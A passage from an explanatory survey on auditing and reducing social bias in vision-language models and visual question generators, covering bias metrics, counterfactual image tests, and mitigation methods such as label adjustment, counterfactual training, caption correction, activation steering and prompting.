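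Fu and colleagues expected stars to get more questions about life off the court, but questions to top-ten players were closer to commentary. They suggest that the model assigns low perplexity to talk about particular points but not to other tennis questions, such as those about injuries or career goals. A question with high perplexity may therefore still be about tennis.

To adapt this to photographs, an auditor could train a model on text about an activity, such as cooking, and use it to check whether questions about male cooks resemble that text more than questions about female cooks do. Each activity would need its own reference text. The auditor could train a second model on text about family life to test whether the questions about women shift toward that topic in particular.

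The Indian interview study also measured associations between words, using vectors trained on the transcripts. Words for men were closer to career words, and words for women were closer to family words. But the transcripts include the candidates' answers, so this measure doesn't isolate the interviewers' habits.

### Asking people how biased a text is

These measures can show that two sets of questions differ, but not how objectionable the difference is. In *Fifty Shades of Bias*, Hada, Seth and colleagues (2023) had people rate 1,000 statements written by GPT-3.5, some of them deliberately biased. Ratings on a fixed scale are often inconsistent, so the researchers used best-worst scaling, in which each annotator saw four statements at a time and chose the most and the least negatively biased. Those two choices settle five of the six comparisons between pairs of statements, leaving only the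 order of the middle two unknown.

Each statement appeared in eight sets of four, and two or three people judged each set. A statement's score is the share of times people chose it as most biased minus the share of times they chose it as least biased, converted to a scale from 0 to 1. For a statement chosen as most biased in 15 of 24 judgments and least biased in 3, the difference is 0.5, which converts to a score of 0.75. To test reliability, Hada and colleagues randomly split the judgments in half and scored the statements separately from each half. The scores from the two halves had a correlation of 0.86.

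GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.81 with these ratings, compared with only 0.32 for a widely used toxicity detector, so a filter for toxic language would miss much of what people consider biased. GPT-4 also underrated some subtle cases. It gave 0.25 to a sentence that blamed a woman's constant stops for delaying a trip, while people gave the sentence 0.61. *BiasGym* (2025) used a model to rate stereotypes in open-ended text, and its ratings matched people's clear preferences 88 percent of the time.

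All 20 of Hada's annotators worked at Microsoft's research lab in India, and other people might rank the statements differently. The scores are also relative, so even if every question in an audit were harmless, one would still rank as the most biased. *WarBias* (2026) uses a more absolute scale, on which people rate how serious the consequences would be if many people believed a stereotype. A similar rating for questions could distinguish a wrong guess about someone's hobby from a suggestion that the person stole a car.

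People can also notice stereotypes that nobody planned to test. *Developing A Framework to Support Human Evaluation of Bias* (2025) used a text about one drunk speaker and one engaging speaker to test a stereotype about Irish drinking. Some expert raters pointed out that "engaging" is an Irish stereotype too. Raters of generated questions would need to see the photographs, and would need to compare sets of questions to notice an imbalance in topics.

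### When the test determines the verdict

Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, argue that unfairness in generative models persists mainly because researchers evaluate it in ways that can't be compared. To illustrate this, they had one language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, write 3,200 texts about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations. They counted how often the texts contained words from a list of stereotypes and recorded the rate for the worst-affected group:

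| Type of text | Highest rate in any group |
|---|---|
| Description of a job applicant | 6.5% |
| Continuation of a story | 23% |
| List of workplace incidents | 13% |
| Human resources memo | 4% |

If an audit flagged any rate above 5 percent, the model would pass on memos and fail on stories. The rate ranged from 9.4 to 12.5 percent when only the random seed changed.

The experiment by Vladimirova and colleagues supports their advice to report prompts and settings, but not their larger claim about why unfairness persists. A model that writes stereotyped stories and neutral memos may be biased in one task and not the other, in which case it is correct to call it biased in the first and unbiased in the second. The 5 percent rule also measures how common stereotypes are, not whether groups differ. When the four types of text were combined, the largest difference between groups was about six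 percentage points.

A proposed "Fairness Card" would list the prompts, settings, groups and scoring method behind any claim of fairness. Its proponents expect the objection that such cards could become a box-checking exercise, and reply that the cards standardize what researchers disclose, not what counts as fair. For a question generator, a card should also list the masked words, the number of questions per photograph, and any refusals, because a system that declines to ask about some groups would otherwise look fair.

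### What these measures miss in questions

Masking gendered words can hide the bias an auditor is looking for. Suppose a system asks "Has her husband arrived yet?" about a woman standing alone. The question presupposes that she has a husband, but an auditor would probably mask both "her" and "husband". And if the system asked men about their wives just as often, no comparison between men and women would show that it assumes everyone is married and straight.

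Auditors can instead extract the assumptions and compare those. Particular words or constructions, called presupposition triggers, signal some assumptions, and *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) lists definite descriptions such as "the doctor" among these triggers. But *Pregnant Questions* (2023), which studied questions about maternal health, points out that searching for triggers misses assumptions that depend on knowledge of the subject. *Don't \`Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) instead prompts a language model to turn a question into a statement and list everything it assumes. An auditor could do this for questions about photographs, then check whether the system assumes more about some groups than others.

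Short questions also give a classifier little information. Suppose a system generates a question about who looks after the children for 10 percent of photographs of women and 2 percent of photographs of men, and "What happened next?" for all the others. Despite this fivefold difference, even an ideal classifier would predict gender correctly only 54 percent of the time. The system's LIC score would be about 30, not far above the 25 expected by chance. An auditor should therefore also compare how often each topic comes up, and read the rare questions, because a single insulting question among thousands would hardly affect any of these scores.

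Photographs can differ in ways that justify different questions. Meister and colleagues found that even the average color of a COCO photograph gives a slight clue to gender, probably because many of the men are on grassy sports fields. If a system asks "Who won?" about every match, its questions will reveal gender without treating anyone unfairly. LIC partly corrects for this by subtracting the score for human-written text, but that also subtracts any bias in the human text. Comparing questions about matched photographs that differ only in the person's apparent group avoids the problem.

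Finally, the scores cover only the groups in the labels. The LIC classifier outputs only "female" or "male", so it can't measure how a system treats nonbinary people. In the COCO data that Wang and colleagues used, the labels also describe only the largest person in each photograph, but a generated question may be about someone else. If a photograph shows a man in front and a woman behind him, and the system generates a question about whether she is his assistant, the audit will count it as a question about a man.

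## Tests that change only the person in the image

Measures such as LIC and DBAC compare text about different photographs, so differences between the photographs may explain some of the bias they find. *Gender Slopes* (2020) raised the same objection to studies of image classifiers, because hairstyles or backgrounds could have caused differences that researchers attributed to gender.

Counterfactual images match in everything except the apparent group of the person shown. If a system receives such images with the same prompt and its questions differ systematically, the person's apparent group must have caused the difference. One pair of images isn't enough to show this, because a system that samples its words can write two different questions about the same picture. The conclusion also holds only if the images match in every other respect, which is hard to achieve.

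### How researchers make matched images

Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2023), in *SocialCounterfactuals*, used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make about 171,000 matched images of people in various occupations. They started with captions such as "A photo of an Asian female doctor" and varied the race, the gender or a physical trait such as obesity, old age or tattoos.

Changing a word or two in a caption can also change the image's background. To limit this, the team made the generator share its attention maps, which link words to parts of the picture, across all the images in a set. The right amount of sharing varies, so they generated 100 candidates for each caption and filtered them with CLIP. They removed images that didn't fit their captions, images that differed too much from the rest of their set, and sets in which CLIP couldn't detect the intended groups. In a sample of sets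 varying race and gender, the last of these filters raised the share of images that fit their captions from 90.8 to 97.5 percent.

An image can fit its caption and still differ from the others in its set in unintended ways. *Pinpoint Counterfactuals* (2024) warns that generators can introduce stereotypes through clothing, poses or background colors, and proposes changing only part of an existing image. Filtering images with CLIP could also introduce bias, because the filter will keep more stereotypical-looking people if CLIP recognizes them more easily.

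Such flaws can lead an auditor to the wrong conclusion. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020) found that classifiers used hair length to guess gender. An audit that didn't control for hair length would have mistaken this for a bias concerning dark-skinned women. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) reports that its faces can differ slightly in brightness even though they were carefully matched. *CounterFace* (2024) uses software to reject distorted faces.

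In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) edited real photographs instead. They started with 48 pictures of people in six occupations and used an image model to change only the face, producing versions for five racial groups and two genders. The measured change was about six times as large inside the face region as outside it.

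Two flaws remained. In 12.1 percent of the versions, the person's expression differed from the most common one for that photograph. This could affect which person a model rates as more approachable, but leaving those versions out hardly changed the results (correlation of 0.94). Some edits also put a woman's face on a man's body, or the reverse. The gap between men's and women's estimated salaries was 14.8 percent for these images and 11.2 percent for the others, so the mismatch may have widened the gap but didn't create it.

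Some philosophers and legal scholars object to this approach because nobody can change a person's race or gender and leave the rest of that person's life the same. Researchers who use these images reply that they are changing a picture, not a person. That is a good answer as long as they only claim that a model responds to visible signs of race or gender.

### An audit of open-ended text

The best template for auditing generated questions is a study of generated descriptions, *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models with Counterfactuals* (Howard, Fraser and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave the 171,000 images to four open models with six prompts, and repeated each combination three times. One prompt asked for five keywords describing "the characteristics of people like the person in this image". None of the prompts mentioned race, gender or body type. The models produced more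 than 12 million responses, and the team collected another 9,600 from GPT-4 Vision.

They scored the text with Perspective, a classifier that estimates how likely a text is to be toxic, and a published list of words associated with competence. When LLaVA-7B wrote keywords, the image of a White man received the most competence words in its set 29 percent of the time, although White men appeared in only 8 percent of the images. White male engineers received 2.67 times as many competence words as Black male engineers, and White male doctors nearly twice as many as White female doctors. Among Black, Latino and Middle Eastern people, however, women received more competence words than men.

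Results also varied by body type. GPT-4 Vision had the lowest toxicity scores, but it refused to give keywords for 23.4 percent of the images of obese men and 21.1 percent of those of obese women. It refused less than 7 percent of the time for every other group in that test.

A larger follow-up covered five open models and GPT-4o, with more than 57 million responses. Howard, Fraser and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals*, gave each matched set *c* the score

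$$\text{MaxToxicity}_c=\max_{g}\,t_{c,g}-\min_{g}\,t_{c,g}$$

where *t* is the toxicity of the response to the image of group *g*. When asked to describe the image, the open models averaged between 0.05 and 0.08 on sets varying race and gender. When asked for the person's characteristics, they averaged between 0.10 and 0.20. A question generator may therefore show less of this bias if it asks about the scene than if it speculates about the person.

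These averages would be above zero even without bias, because two responses rarely get exactly the same score. Larger sets also tend to have a larger range. If an unbiased model's toxicity scores were distributed uniformly at random between 0 and 0.2, its average MaxToxicity would be about 0.16 for sets of 10 images and 0.19 for sets of 30. This may partly explain why the sets varying race and physical traits scored highest, since they had 30 images and the others had 10 or 12.

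Identifying which group's images produced the most toxic text in each set is more informative. Images of Black people did so in 40 to 50 percent of the cases examined, compared with the 17 percent expected if all 12 combinations of race and gender were equally likely. Images of obese people did so in 60 to 80 percent, compared with an expected 20 percent. Perspective's scores agreed substantially with human ratings, but Howard and colleagues acknowledge that it may be biased when it rates text about some groups.

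The researchers also looked for words that a model used unusually often for one group, then had GPT-4o pick out the stereotypes. These included "basketball" and "inner-city" for Black men, "studious" for young Asians, and "lazy" for obese Latino people. Yet when the models rated people's job performance or suitability on a numerical scale, most differences between groups were negligible, so an audit that used only ratings would have missed most of the stereotypes. The main exception was lower ratings for obese people.

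The five open models again produced the most toxic text about Black people when given 4,934 real photographs, so the results don't depend entirely on generated images.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*VIGNETTE* (Raj, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tests three models on images of two generated people side by side, with fixed answer choices. It includes more than 30 million pairs, assembled from about 12,000 images per gender. The test covers 75 activities and has four kinds of question: what the people are doing, who is better or worse at the activity, who has a trait such as honesty, and whom to select for a role.

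The answers often conflicted. The models linked Black, Moroccan and Nepali people with negative traits but frequently chose them for roles. They treated German and Greek people as capable but rarely chose them. However, the generator made each person's picture separately, so two cooks could differ in clothes, pose and kitchen as well as group.

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *VISBIAS*, used 700 real photographs from the web, ten for each combination of five races, two genders and seven occupations. They gave five models explicit and implicit tests. In the explicit tests, they asked directly about a person's income, education, politics or religion. In the implicit tests, they gave the models ordinary tasks in which bias might appear, such as describing a photograph or completing a form.

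For the description task, each model wrote 16 descriptions of every photograph, or 11,200 in all. "Doctor" was typical of some models' descriptions of men, and "nurse" of some models' descriptions of women, although the dataset had equal numbers of male and female doctors and nurses. This may be bias, but the men in the photographs the researchers found online may also have been easier to recognize as doctors than the women. Other words, such as "hijab" in descriptions of Middle Eastern people, reflected visible differences between the photographs.

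In the form task, the models completed a personal information form that already had five details filled in. The form contained no photograph of a person, so this task measured associations between words. The researchers found 370 strong links between details, such as one between Asian people and Buddhism, and had people rate how biased each was. Some of these links may have arisen by chance, because each model completed only 400 forms and the researchers excluded only links based on a single sample.

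Huang and colleagues conclude that explicit bias was modest and implicit bias was stronger. This is plausible, but the tasks had no common scale, so the study can't show how much stronger implicit bias was.

Unmatched photographs can also change the result. Chen and colleagues compared Gemini's answers on the two datasets. They measured how far each group's mix of answers was from the overall mix, with zero meaning no difference:

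| Group | Salary, unmatched photos | Salary, matched photos | Education, unmatched photos | Education, matched photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 7.5 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Men | 11.7 | 4.7 | 7.0 | 0.8 |
| White | 6.8 | 2.6 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Black | 19.4 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| Asian | 12.6 | 3.1 | 7.5 | 2.1 |
| Latino | 11.5 | 4.7 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Middle Eastern | 25.8 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

All the salary differences were smaller with matched photographs, but three of the education differences were larger. Uncontrolled photographs can therefore hide bias as well as exaggerate it. The datasets covered somewhat different occupations, which may partly explain these results.

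Making a model larger doesn't reliably reduce its bias. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 CLIP-type models, which classify images and don't write text. One task was to tell blond hair from other hair in photographs of celebrities. They recorded each model's accuracy on the group it handled worst, typically blond men. Larger models tended to do better (correlation of 0.48), but they often had better training data too. When only size differed, the larger model did worse in 16 of 26 comparisons, and across all 26 its accuracy was an average of 0.6 percentage points lower.

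The amount and quality of training data mattered more consistently. Models trained on data that another network had filtered for quality had the highest average score, 86.2 percent. Ghate and colleagues had found the strongest associations in models trained on data filtered this way, so an encoder can have strong associations and still be fairly accurate for the group it handles worst.

Bias can also come from examples in the prompt. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* kept the test photographs the same and changed the gender of the people in up to eight examples. Its bias score was the error rate for men minus the error rate for women, so a negative score favors men. In one test, models chose between "his" and "her" for a person at work. MiniCPM scored −27.5 with no examples and +27.2 with eight examples showing only women.

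The effect on captions was smaller. Phi-3.5 scored −0.1 without examples, −1.9 with eight male examples and +2.1 with eight female ones. Standard caption-quality scores barely changed. When the models answered questions, the gender of the people in the examples had no clear effect, probably because the answers seldom needed gendered words. Generated questions often need them, so a developer who includes sample questions in a prompt should test different sets of examples.

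### Why the results disagree

The same model can appear to favor different groups in different tests. When GPT-5 had to choose whether a man or a matched woman looked more educated, it tended to pick the man. When it was shown one person at a time and had to choose an education level, it gave women higher levels on average. Chen and colleagues used the same images for both tests, so the photographs can't explain the reversal.

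A forced choice can make a slight preference look overwhelming, because a model that always gives its most likely answer will pick the same group every time. In 79 percent of the group pairings compared on income, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the same group more than 90 percent of the time. Models were also prompted to imitate how people might judge others, even if the judgment was a stereotype. A model could do this accurately without using the stereotype when it writes questions.

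Refusals complicate the comparison further. Chen and colleagues discarded 19.2 percent of their paired comparisons, mostly because of refusals. The discarded share was similar for men and women and varied modestly by race, but it varied more by race when the question was which person the model would feel more comfortable approaching. Huang and colleagues counted refusals as unbiased, and when they used a method that avoided some refusals, Gemini's answers became less consistent. Counting refusals as unbiased can hide a difference like the one in the 2024 keyword test, in which GPT-4 Vision refused far more often for obese people.

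The wording of a prompt also affects the answer. In *Ask Me Again Differently*, Malik, Abdullah and colleagues (2025) showed five models 5,010 real face photographs and asked about 100 personality traits, with each question worded in five ways, such as "Does the person look [trait]?" and "Can this person be described as [trait]?" The probability of "yes" changed significantly with the wording. The gap between groups may not have changed, because a new wording could make "yes" more likely by the same amount for every group.

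The GRAS benchmark counts how many of 100 traits show a statistically significant difference between groups, averaged over gender, race, age and skin tone. All five models scored between 98 and 100. The score exaggerates the problem because a trait counts if any one of the five wordings gives a significant result. If the five tests were independent, an unbiased model would score about 23 by chance. With so many photographs, very small differences can also be significant, and the photographs weren't matched. A score near 100 therefore shows that differences were common but not how large they were.

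### An audit for a question generator

Nobody appears to have used matched images to audit a question generator, but researchers have tried most of the necessary steps on other kinds of text.

The auditor would start with real photographs of the kind the system will receive and edit only the person. Like Chen and colleagues, the auditor should edit every version, even the one that keeps the person's original group, so that all versions have similar editing flaws. People should then check the versions for differences in expression, clothing and brightness. For a system like Multi-VQG, the auditor would also have to edit the same person consistently across five photographs, which none of these studies attempted. Marin-Llobet and colleagues instead hid all signs of gender, which tests what a model assumes rather than how it treats visibly different people.

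Next, the system would generate many questions for each image with the same prompt and settings. VisBias similarly used 16 descriptions per photograph, and the 2024 audits used three responses per prompt. If 15 percent of a system's questions about women and 10 percent of those about men concern family, the auditor needs about 680 independent questions per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Questions about the same image tend to be similar, so adding photographs helps more than adding questions per photograph. A system that always picks the most likely word will repeat the same question for a given image, so the auditor can test it only by adding photographs or examining its word probabilities.

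The auditor can then compare the questions in three ways. For topics, the average difference across *N* matched pairs is

$$D=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(r_{i,\text{woman}}-r_{i,\text{man}}\right)$$

where *r* is the share of questions about a topic, such as family, for each version of photograph *i*. For naming, a change from "he" to "she" is expected, but a change from "the engineer" to "the girl" is not. For presuppositions, the auditor would count the assumptions that the image doesn't support. Researchers have compared topics in interview questions and extracted assumptions from written ones. Applying all three comparisons to questions about matched images is a proposal.

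To find out how large a difference could arise by chance, the auditor can shuffle the labels. Suppose there are 48 pairs of images, with 20 questions per image, and *D* is 5 percentage points. For each pair, the auditor flips a coin to decide whether to swap the labels "woman" and "man", then recalculates *D*. The auditor repeats this thousands of times. If a difference of 5 points or more appears in only 1 percent of the repetitions, the original difference is probably not due to chance. Each image's questions must stay together, because they aren't independent. Chen and colleagues similarly resampled whole photographs when they calculated uncertainty ranges. If the auditor tests many topics, the threshold should also be stricter, because some topics will differ by chance.

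The final step is to find the source of the bias by changing one component's input or replacing the component itself. In a simple two-stage system, the auditor can change "man" to "woman" in a description and see whether the second stage generates a different question. If the question stays the same, but the complete system still generates different questions for the two photographs, other differences in the descriptions are the likely cause.

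In the end-to-end version of Multi-VQG, an auditor could change the photograph and the recognition model's nouns separately. This table shows invented rates of questions about family:

| | Recognition model's noun is "man" | Recognition model's noun is "woman" |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph shows a man | 10% | 18% |
| Photograph shows a woman | 12% | 20% |

In this example of a proposed design, the noun adds 8 points and the photograph adds 2, so the auditor should examine how the question writer uses the noun. If the bottom-right rate were 26 percent, the two together would add 16 points, more than the 10 from their separate effects. That would be evidence that the biases compound, which the VL-BERT study didn't test.

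With a large vision-language model, an auditor can replace the image with a sentence describing the person. Howard and colleagues did this with the language models underlying their five open models. The toxicity differences in the text-only and image versions correlated at between 0.50 and 0.77, which suggests that the language models were one source of the bias. For most models, the differences were larger with images. The comparison isn't exact, because the sentence stated the person's race or gender and the image prompt didn't.

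Raj and colleagues ran a similar test on Llama 3.2. The model selected British and other European people more often with images, and Chinese, Thai, Vietnamese and Pakistani people more often without them. They attribute this to the vision component, but the generated pictures may also have portrayed some groups less favorably. An auditor could check this by repeating the test with edited photographs, or by connecting different vision encoders to the same language model, as *From Global to Local* did with ten CLIP models.

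## Ways to reduce the bias, and what they cost

When an audit traces biased questions to one component, a developer can retrain that component, adjust its output or change another component to compensate. *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2023) sorts such methods by whether they change the data before training, change the training itself or correct the results afterward. A developer who rents a model from another company and can't see its data or parameters can use only the last kind.

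Researchers developed the main methods on labels, image searches, captions and answers. Their value for generated questions is therefore mostly a matter of inference.

### Adjusting the labels from the image reader

Zhao and colleagues accompanied their 2017 measurements of bias amplification with a correction called Reducing Bias Amplification, or RBA. It leaves the trained model alone and changes how the system chooses labels. For each activity, the share of men among the people doing it has to stay close to their share in the training data:

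$$b^*-\gamma\;\le\;\frac{M}{M+W}\;\le\;b^*+\gamma$$

Here *M* and *W* are the numbers of photographs in which the system labels the person as a man or a woman, *b\** is the men's share in the training data, and *γ* is a margin of 0.05. Men made up 33 percent of the cooks in the training data, so the limits for cooking are 28 and 38 percent.

The constraint applies to all the photographs together, which makes an exact solution impractical. RBA instead labels the photographs one at a time, checks the shares, adjusts the scores and starts again, for up to 100 rounds. For the lower limit on male cooks, the size of the adjustment, *λ*, starts at zero and changes after each round:

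$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\left(0,\;\lambda+\eta\left[(b^*-\gamma)(M+W)-M\right]\right)$$

Suppose the step size *η* is 0.1 and the model labels 100 people as cooks, 16 of them men. That is 12 fewer than the lower limit of 28, so *λ* rises to 1.2. In the next round, "man cooking" gains 1.2 points relative to "woman cooking" in every photograph. A cook who is clearly a woman keeps her label, but the label changes to "man cooking" wherever "woman cooking" led by less than 1.2 points.

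On the imSitu test photographs, RBA cut mean amplification by 40.5 percent, from 0.042 to 0.025, while accuracy fell only from 24.14 to 24.01 percent. On COCO, amplification fell by 47.5 percent, with an equally small loss of accuracy. But the correction was far from complete. The number of imSitu verbs outside their limits fell only from 149 to 102, and men's share of the predicted cooks rose from 16 to 20 percent, still well below 33 percent.

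RBA adjusts predictions toward the proportions in the training data, so even a perfect correction would stop near 33 percent. That share depends on which photographs people posted online and which ones the dataset's builders collected. RBA removes only what the model added to the imbalance already in the data.

The method also assumes that new photographs have the same mix of people as the training data. Suppose a restaurant group uploads 100 photographs of its cooks, 80 of them men. If the method limits the share labeled as men to 38 percent, meeting that limit would mean labeling at least 42 of the men as women. Changing the target to 50 percent would still mislabel at least 30. A captioner that wrote "person" when its confidence was low would avoid both errors.

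Zhao and colleagues tested RBA only on labels. In Multi-VQG, RBA could adjust the nouns from the recognition model. But five photographs are too few to calculate shares, so a developer would have to work out the adjustments beforehand on a larger collection. Even with accurate labels, the question-writing model could still treat "man" and "woman" differently.

### Retraining the encoders

A vision encoder produces no labels to adjust, so developers have to change the encoder or the way a system uses it. In an early example, *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*, Berg, Hall and colleagues (2022) froze CLIP and placed two trainable vectors in front of descriptions such as "a photo of a smart person". They trained the vectors to keep a classifier from predicting the gender of the person in a photograph based on how well the photograph matched each description.

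The vectors could achieve this by giving every photograph the same score, which would make CLIP useless. To prevent that, the team also trained them to keep matching ordinary photographs with the right captions. Without this second training goal, two measures of gender bias in image search fell by 69 to 80 percent, but performance on other tasks fell by up to 25 percent. With both goals, the bias measures fell by 52 to 65 percent, and performance on other tasks changed by −1 to +3 percent.

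*Debiasing Vison-Language Models with Text-Only Training* (2024) tunes CLIP's prompts on balanced text from a language model and reports performance comparable to that of methods that need images. Neither approach would help the versions of Multi-VQG that use CLIP, because both change the text given to CLIP. Multi-VQG uses only CLIP's image encoder, whose output would not change.

In *Freeze and Reveal*, Kavuri, Karanam and colleagues (2025) retrained the image half and the text half separately, freezing the other each time. They trained on celebrity photographs and captions that went against stereotypes about men's and women's faces, judged by features such as beards, bangs and smiles. They then tested how accurately each model recognized the gender of people pictured in various occupations, using photographs of one or two people. The gap is the difference between accuracy for men and for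 women.

| Model and retrained part | One person: accuracy | One person: gap | Two people: accuracy | Two people: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, original | 94% | 6 points | 56% | 30 points |
| CLIP, text half | 94% | 5 | 57% | 17 |
| CLIP, image half | 97% | 0 | 58% | 8 |
| CLIP, both | 97% | 0 | 63% | 7 |
| PaliGemma2, original | 63% | 33 | 68% | 45 |
| PaliGemma2, text half | 99% | 1 | 75% | 7 |
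| PaliGemma2, image half | 40% | 3 | 56% | 18 |
| PaliGemma2, both | 97% | 1 | 81% | 10 |

Kavuri and colleagues conclude that the image half is more biased in CLIP and the text half in PaliGemma2. But they measured where retraining helped most, which isn't necessarily where the bias came from. PaliGemma2's text half has about five times as many parameters as its image half, which the researchers suggest is why retraining the text half had more effect.

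The table also shows why a small gap can mislead. Retraining PaliGemma2's image half cut the gap for single people from 33 points to 3, but it left the model almost equally bad at recognizing men and women. Accuracy fell to 40 percent, below the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

Another method in the study failed more completely. To try to remove stereotypes from CLIP, the team fine-tuned it on stereotyped examples and then subtracted part of the resulting change from the original parameters. Accuracy for single people fell from 94 percent to between 17 and 46 percent.

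Better gender recognition could help a question generator choose between "he" and "she", but it wouldn't necessarily reduce bias in what the generator asks. It might make that bias worse, as happened with Equalizer's captions.

### Training on swapped examples

Swapping "man" and "woman" in the training text is a simple way to weaken the link between gender and activities. In *Counterfactually Measuring and Eliminating Social Bias in Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, Zhang, Wang and Sang (2022) compared this with three other methods on the same model design, ALBEF. They masked the activity or occupation in captions such as "The woman is shopping" and measured how much the probability of the right word changed when they reversed the gender in both the image and the caption.

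| Training method | Bias for activities | Bias for occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 13.0 | 14.8 |
| Swapping gendered words in captions | 11.2 | 12.5 |
| Randomly switching off more of the network during training | 11.2 | 13.5 |
| Editing the gender of faces in images | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| FairVLP | 7.0 | 7.7 |

FairVLP is the team's own method. It swaps the gendered word in the caption and makes small changes to the pixels until the model mistakes a woman for a man, or the reverse. Training then penalizes the model for predicting different words for the two versions:

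$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{words}}+\alpha\,D_{\text{KL}}\left(P_{\text{original}}\,\|\,P_{\text{swapped}}\right)$$

The first term measures how well the model fills in the masked words. The second is zero when its predictions for the two versions are identical, and *α* sets the balance between the two terms. Plain swapping trains the model on more balanced examples but does not penalize it for treating the two versions differently.

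FairVLP roughly halved the bias with almost no loss of accuracy in image search. After fine-tuning, the model ranked the right photograph first 78.9 percent of the time on one test set, compared with 79.4 percent after ordinary training, and did equally well on another. But the bias comparison favors FairVLP, because the test used the same kind of pixel changes as its training. A fairer test would use photographs that look different to people as well as to the model.

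Zhang and colleagues also measured the bias before fine-tuning. Cabello and colleagues' experiments with gender-neutral captions suggest that such gains may not last, so a developer of a question generator would do better to apply the penalty during the final training on questions. The developer could use edited photographs from an audit as the pairs, as long as they kept others for testing. The penalty should cover the question's topic and any assumptions about the person, but not the pronoun, which may need to change.

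### Repairing captions before they become questions

In a two-stage system, a developer can correct the description before the question writer receives it. Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2023), in *Model-Agnostic Gender Debiased Image Captioning*, built a correction model for captions called LIBRA. They had no large collection of biased captions paired with good ones, so they made biased versions of COCO's human-written captions:

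1. They masked the gendered words and trained a classifier to guess the gender from the rest. Where it guessed wrong, as it might for a woman wearing a tie, they swapped the gendered word. The new caption was false but fitted the stereotype.
2. They used T5 to replace 15 percent of the words in other captions, leaving the gendered words alone. They kept a new version only if it made the gender easier to guess.
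3. They applied both changes to a further set of captions.
4. They trained a second model to restore the original caption, given the photograph and the biased version with some of its words masked.

Step 2 uses T5's stereotypes. If T5 tends to put women in kitchens, its replacements will supply examples of the bias that the corrector has to learn to undo. The full training set had 114,568 biased captions.

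The finished corrector works on the output of any captioner, without retraining the captioner. Hirota and colleagues report that it reduced both gender errors and stereotyped wording in most of the captioners they tested. In one example, it changed "boy" to "girl" in a caption about a skateboarder. In another, it changed a baseball bat to a plastic frisbee. The captioner had apparently produced the bat because it associated bats with boys.

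The loss in quality from reducing bias is hard to measure because standard metrics give higher scores to captions that resemble human ones. Human captions tend to describe women as posing and men as standing, so a caption could score lower for avoiding that stereotype.

In a two-stage question generator, this kind of correction could keep the second stage from using a wrong guess as fact, but it wouldn't remove stereotypes that the second stage adds. A developer could train a similar corrector on questions, to change "What is the girl typing?" back to "What is the engineer typing?" But the corrector would process one question at a time, so it couldn't detect that women get more questions about their families than men do.

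### Steering the model's internal states

Large vision-language models are expensive to retrain, so some researchers instead change a model's internal calculations while it runs. In *Unveiling the "Fairness Seesaw"*, Lan, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) did this with a method called RES-FAIR. They asked models questions such as which gender is likely to do a better job as a computer scientist. The options included "male", "female" and "equal", and an answer such as "equal" or "both" counted as fair.

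At each layer, a model represents its input as vectors. The team took vectors from the late layers, sent them straight to the final layer and recorded whether the resulting answer was fair. They averaged the vectors that led to fair answers and those that led to biased ones. When the model ran normally, they removed the part of each vector *v* that pointed in the biased direction *b*:

$$v'=v-\frac{v\cdot b}{b\cdot b}\,b$$

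They then strengthened the fair direction. The paper's formula for this last step can't be quite complete, because taken literally it would discard everything except the fair direction, and the model could no longer answer questions about pictures.

Lan and colleagues compared steering with two kinds of fine-tuning on the same models. One was LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. The other trained the model to prefer fair answers and penalized uneven probabilities. The first number in each cell of the table is the share of fair answers about gender. The second measures how far the probabilities for men and women were from 50–50, where zero is an even split.

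| Model | Original | LoRA | Preference training with penalty | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 55% / 0.235 | 57% / 0.308 | 64% / 0.216 | 68% / 0.221 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 77% / 0.201 | 68% / 0.215 | 70% / 0.101 | 84% / 0.096 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 70% / 0.229 | 73% / 0.231 | 80% / 0.171 | 82% / 0.169 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 75% / 0.116 | 80% / 0.208 | 80% / 0.039 | 86% / 0.027 |

Steering produced the most fair answers in all four models, and accuracy on a standard set of questions about images fell by less than 0.3 points. But when the steering strength was poorly set, one model produced garbled text, answering "Fair fair" and then "genders are no not non-equal".

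These tests asked for the model's opinion of men and women in general. A question generator rarely has to state such an opinion, and a model that has learned to answer "both" may still ask a female chef about her children. To adapt the method, a developer could sort the internal vectors by whether the resulting question made an unsupported assumption about the person. The developer would need access to those vectors, which companies that sell the use of their models usually don't give.

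### Telling the model not to guess

Prompting is the easiest remedy to try. In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave 18 language models 212 neutral questions, such as how to apply for a business loan, and told them to work out the gender, race, income, location and education of the person asking. Several models, including GPT-4.1 Mini and Grok-4, guessed nearly every time, usually that the person was male, white and well educated.

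The team then added an instruction not to rely on stereotypes or generalizations and to answer "Unknown" if there were no clear clues. Without any fine-tuning, guesses about gender and race almost disappeared, though some guesses about education remained.

The comparison probably overstates how much the warning about stereotypes helped, because the new prompt also allowed models to answer "Unknown", and that may have mattered more. The original prompt listed only options such as "Male" and "Female" and asked for the best one, so a model had to depart from the instructions to abstain. Some models made guesses even though they described them as speculative or biased.

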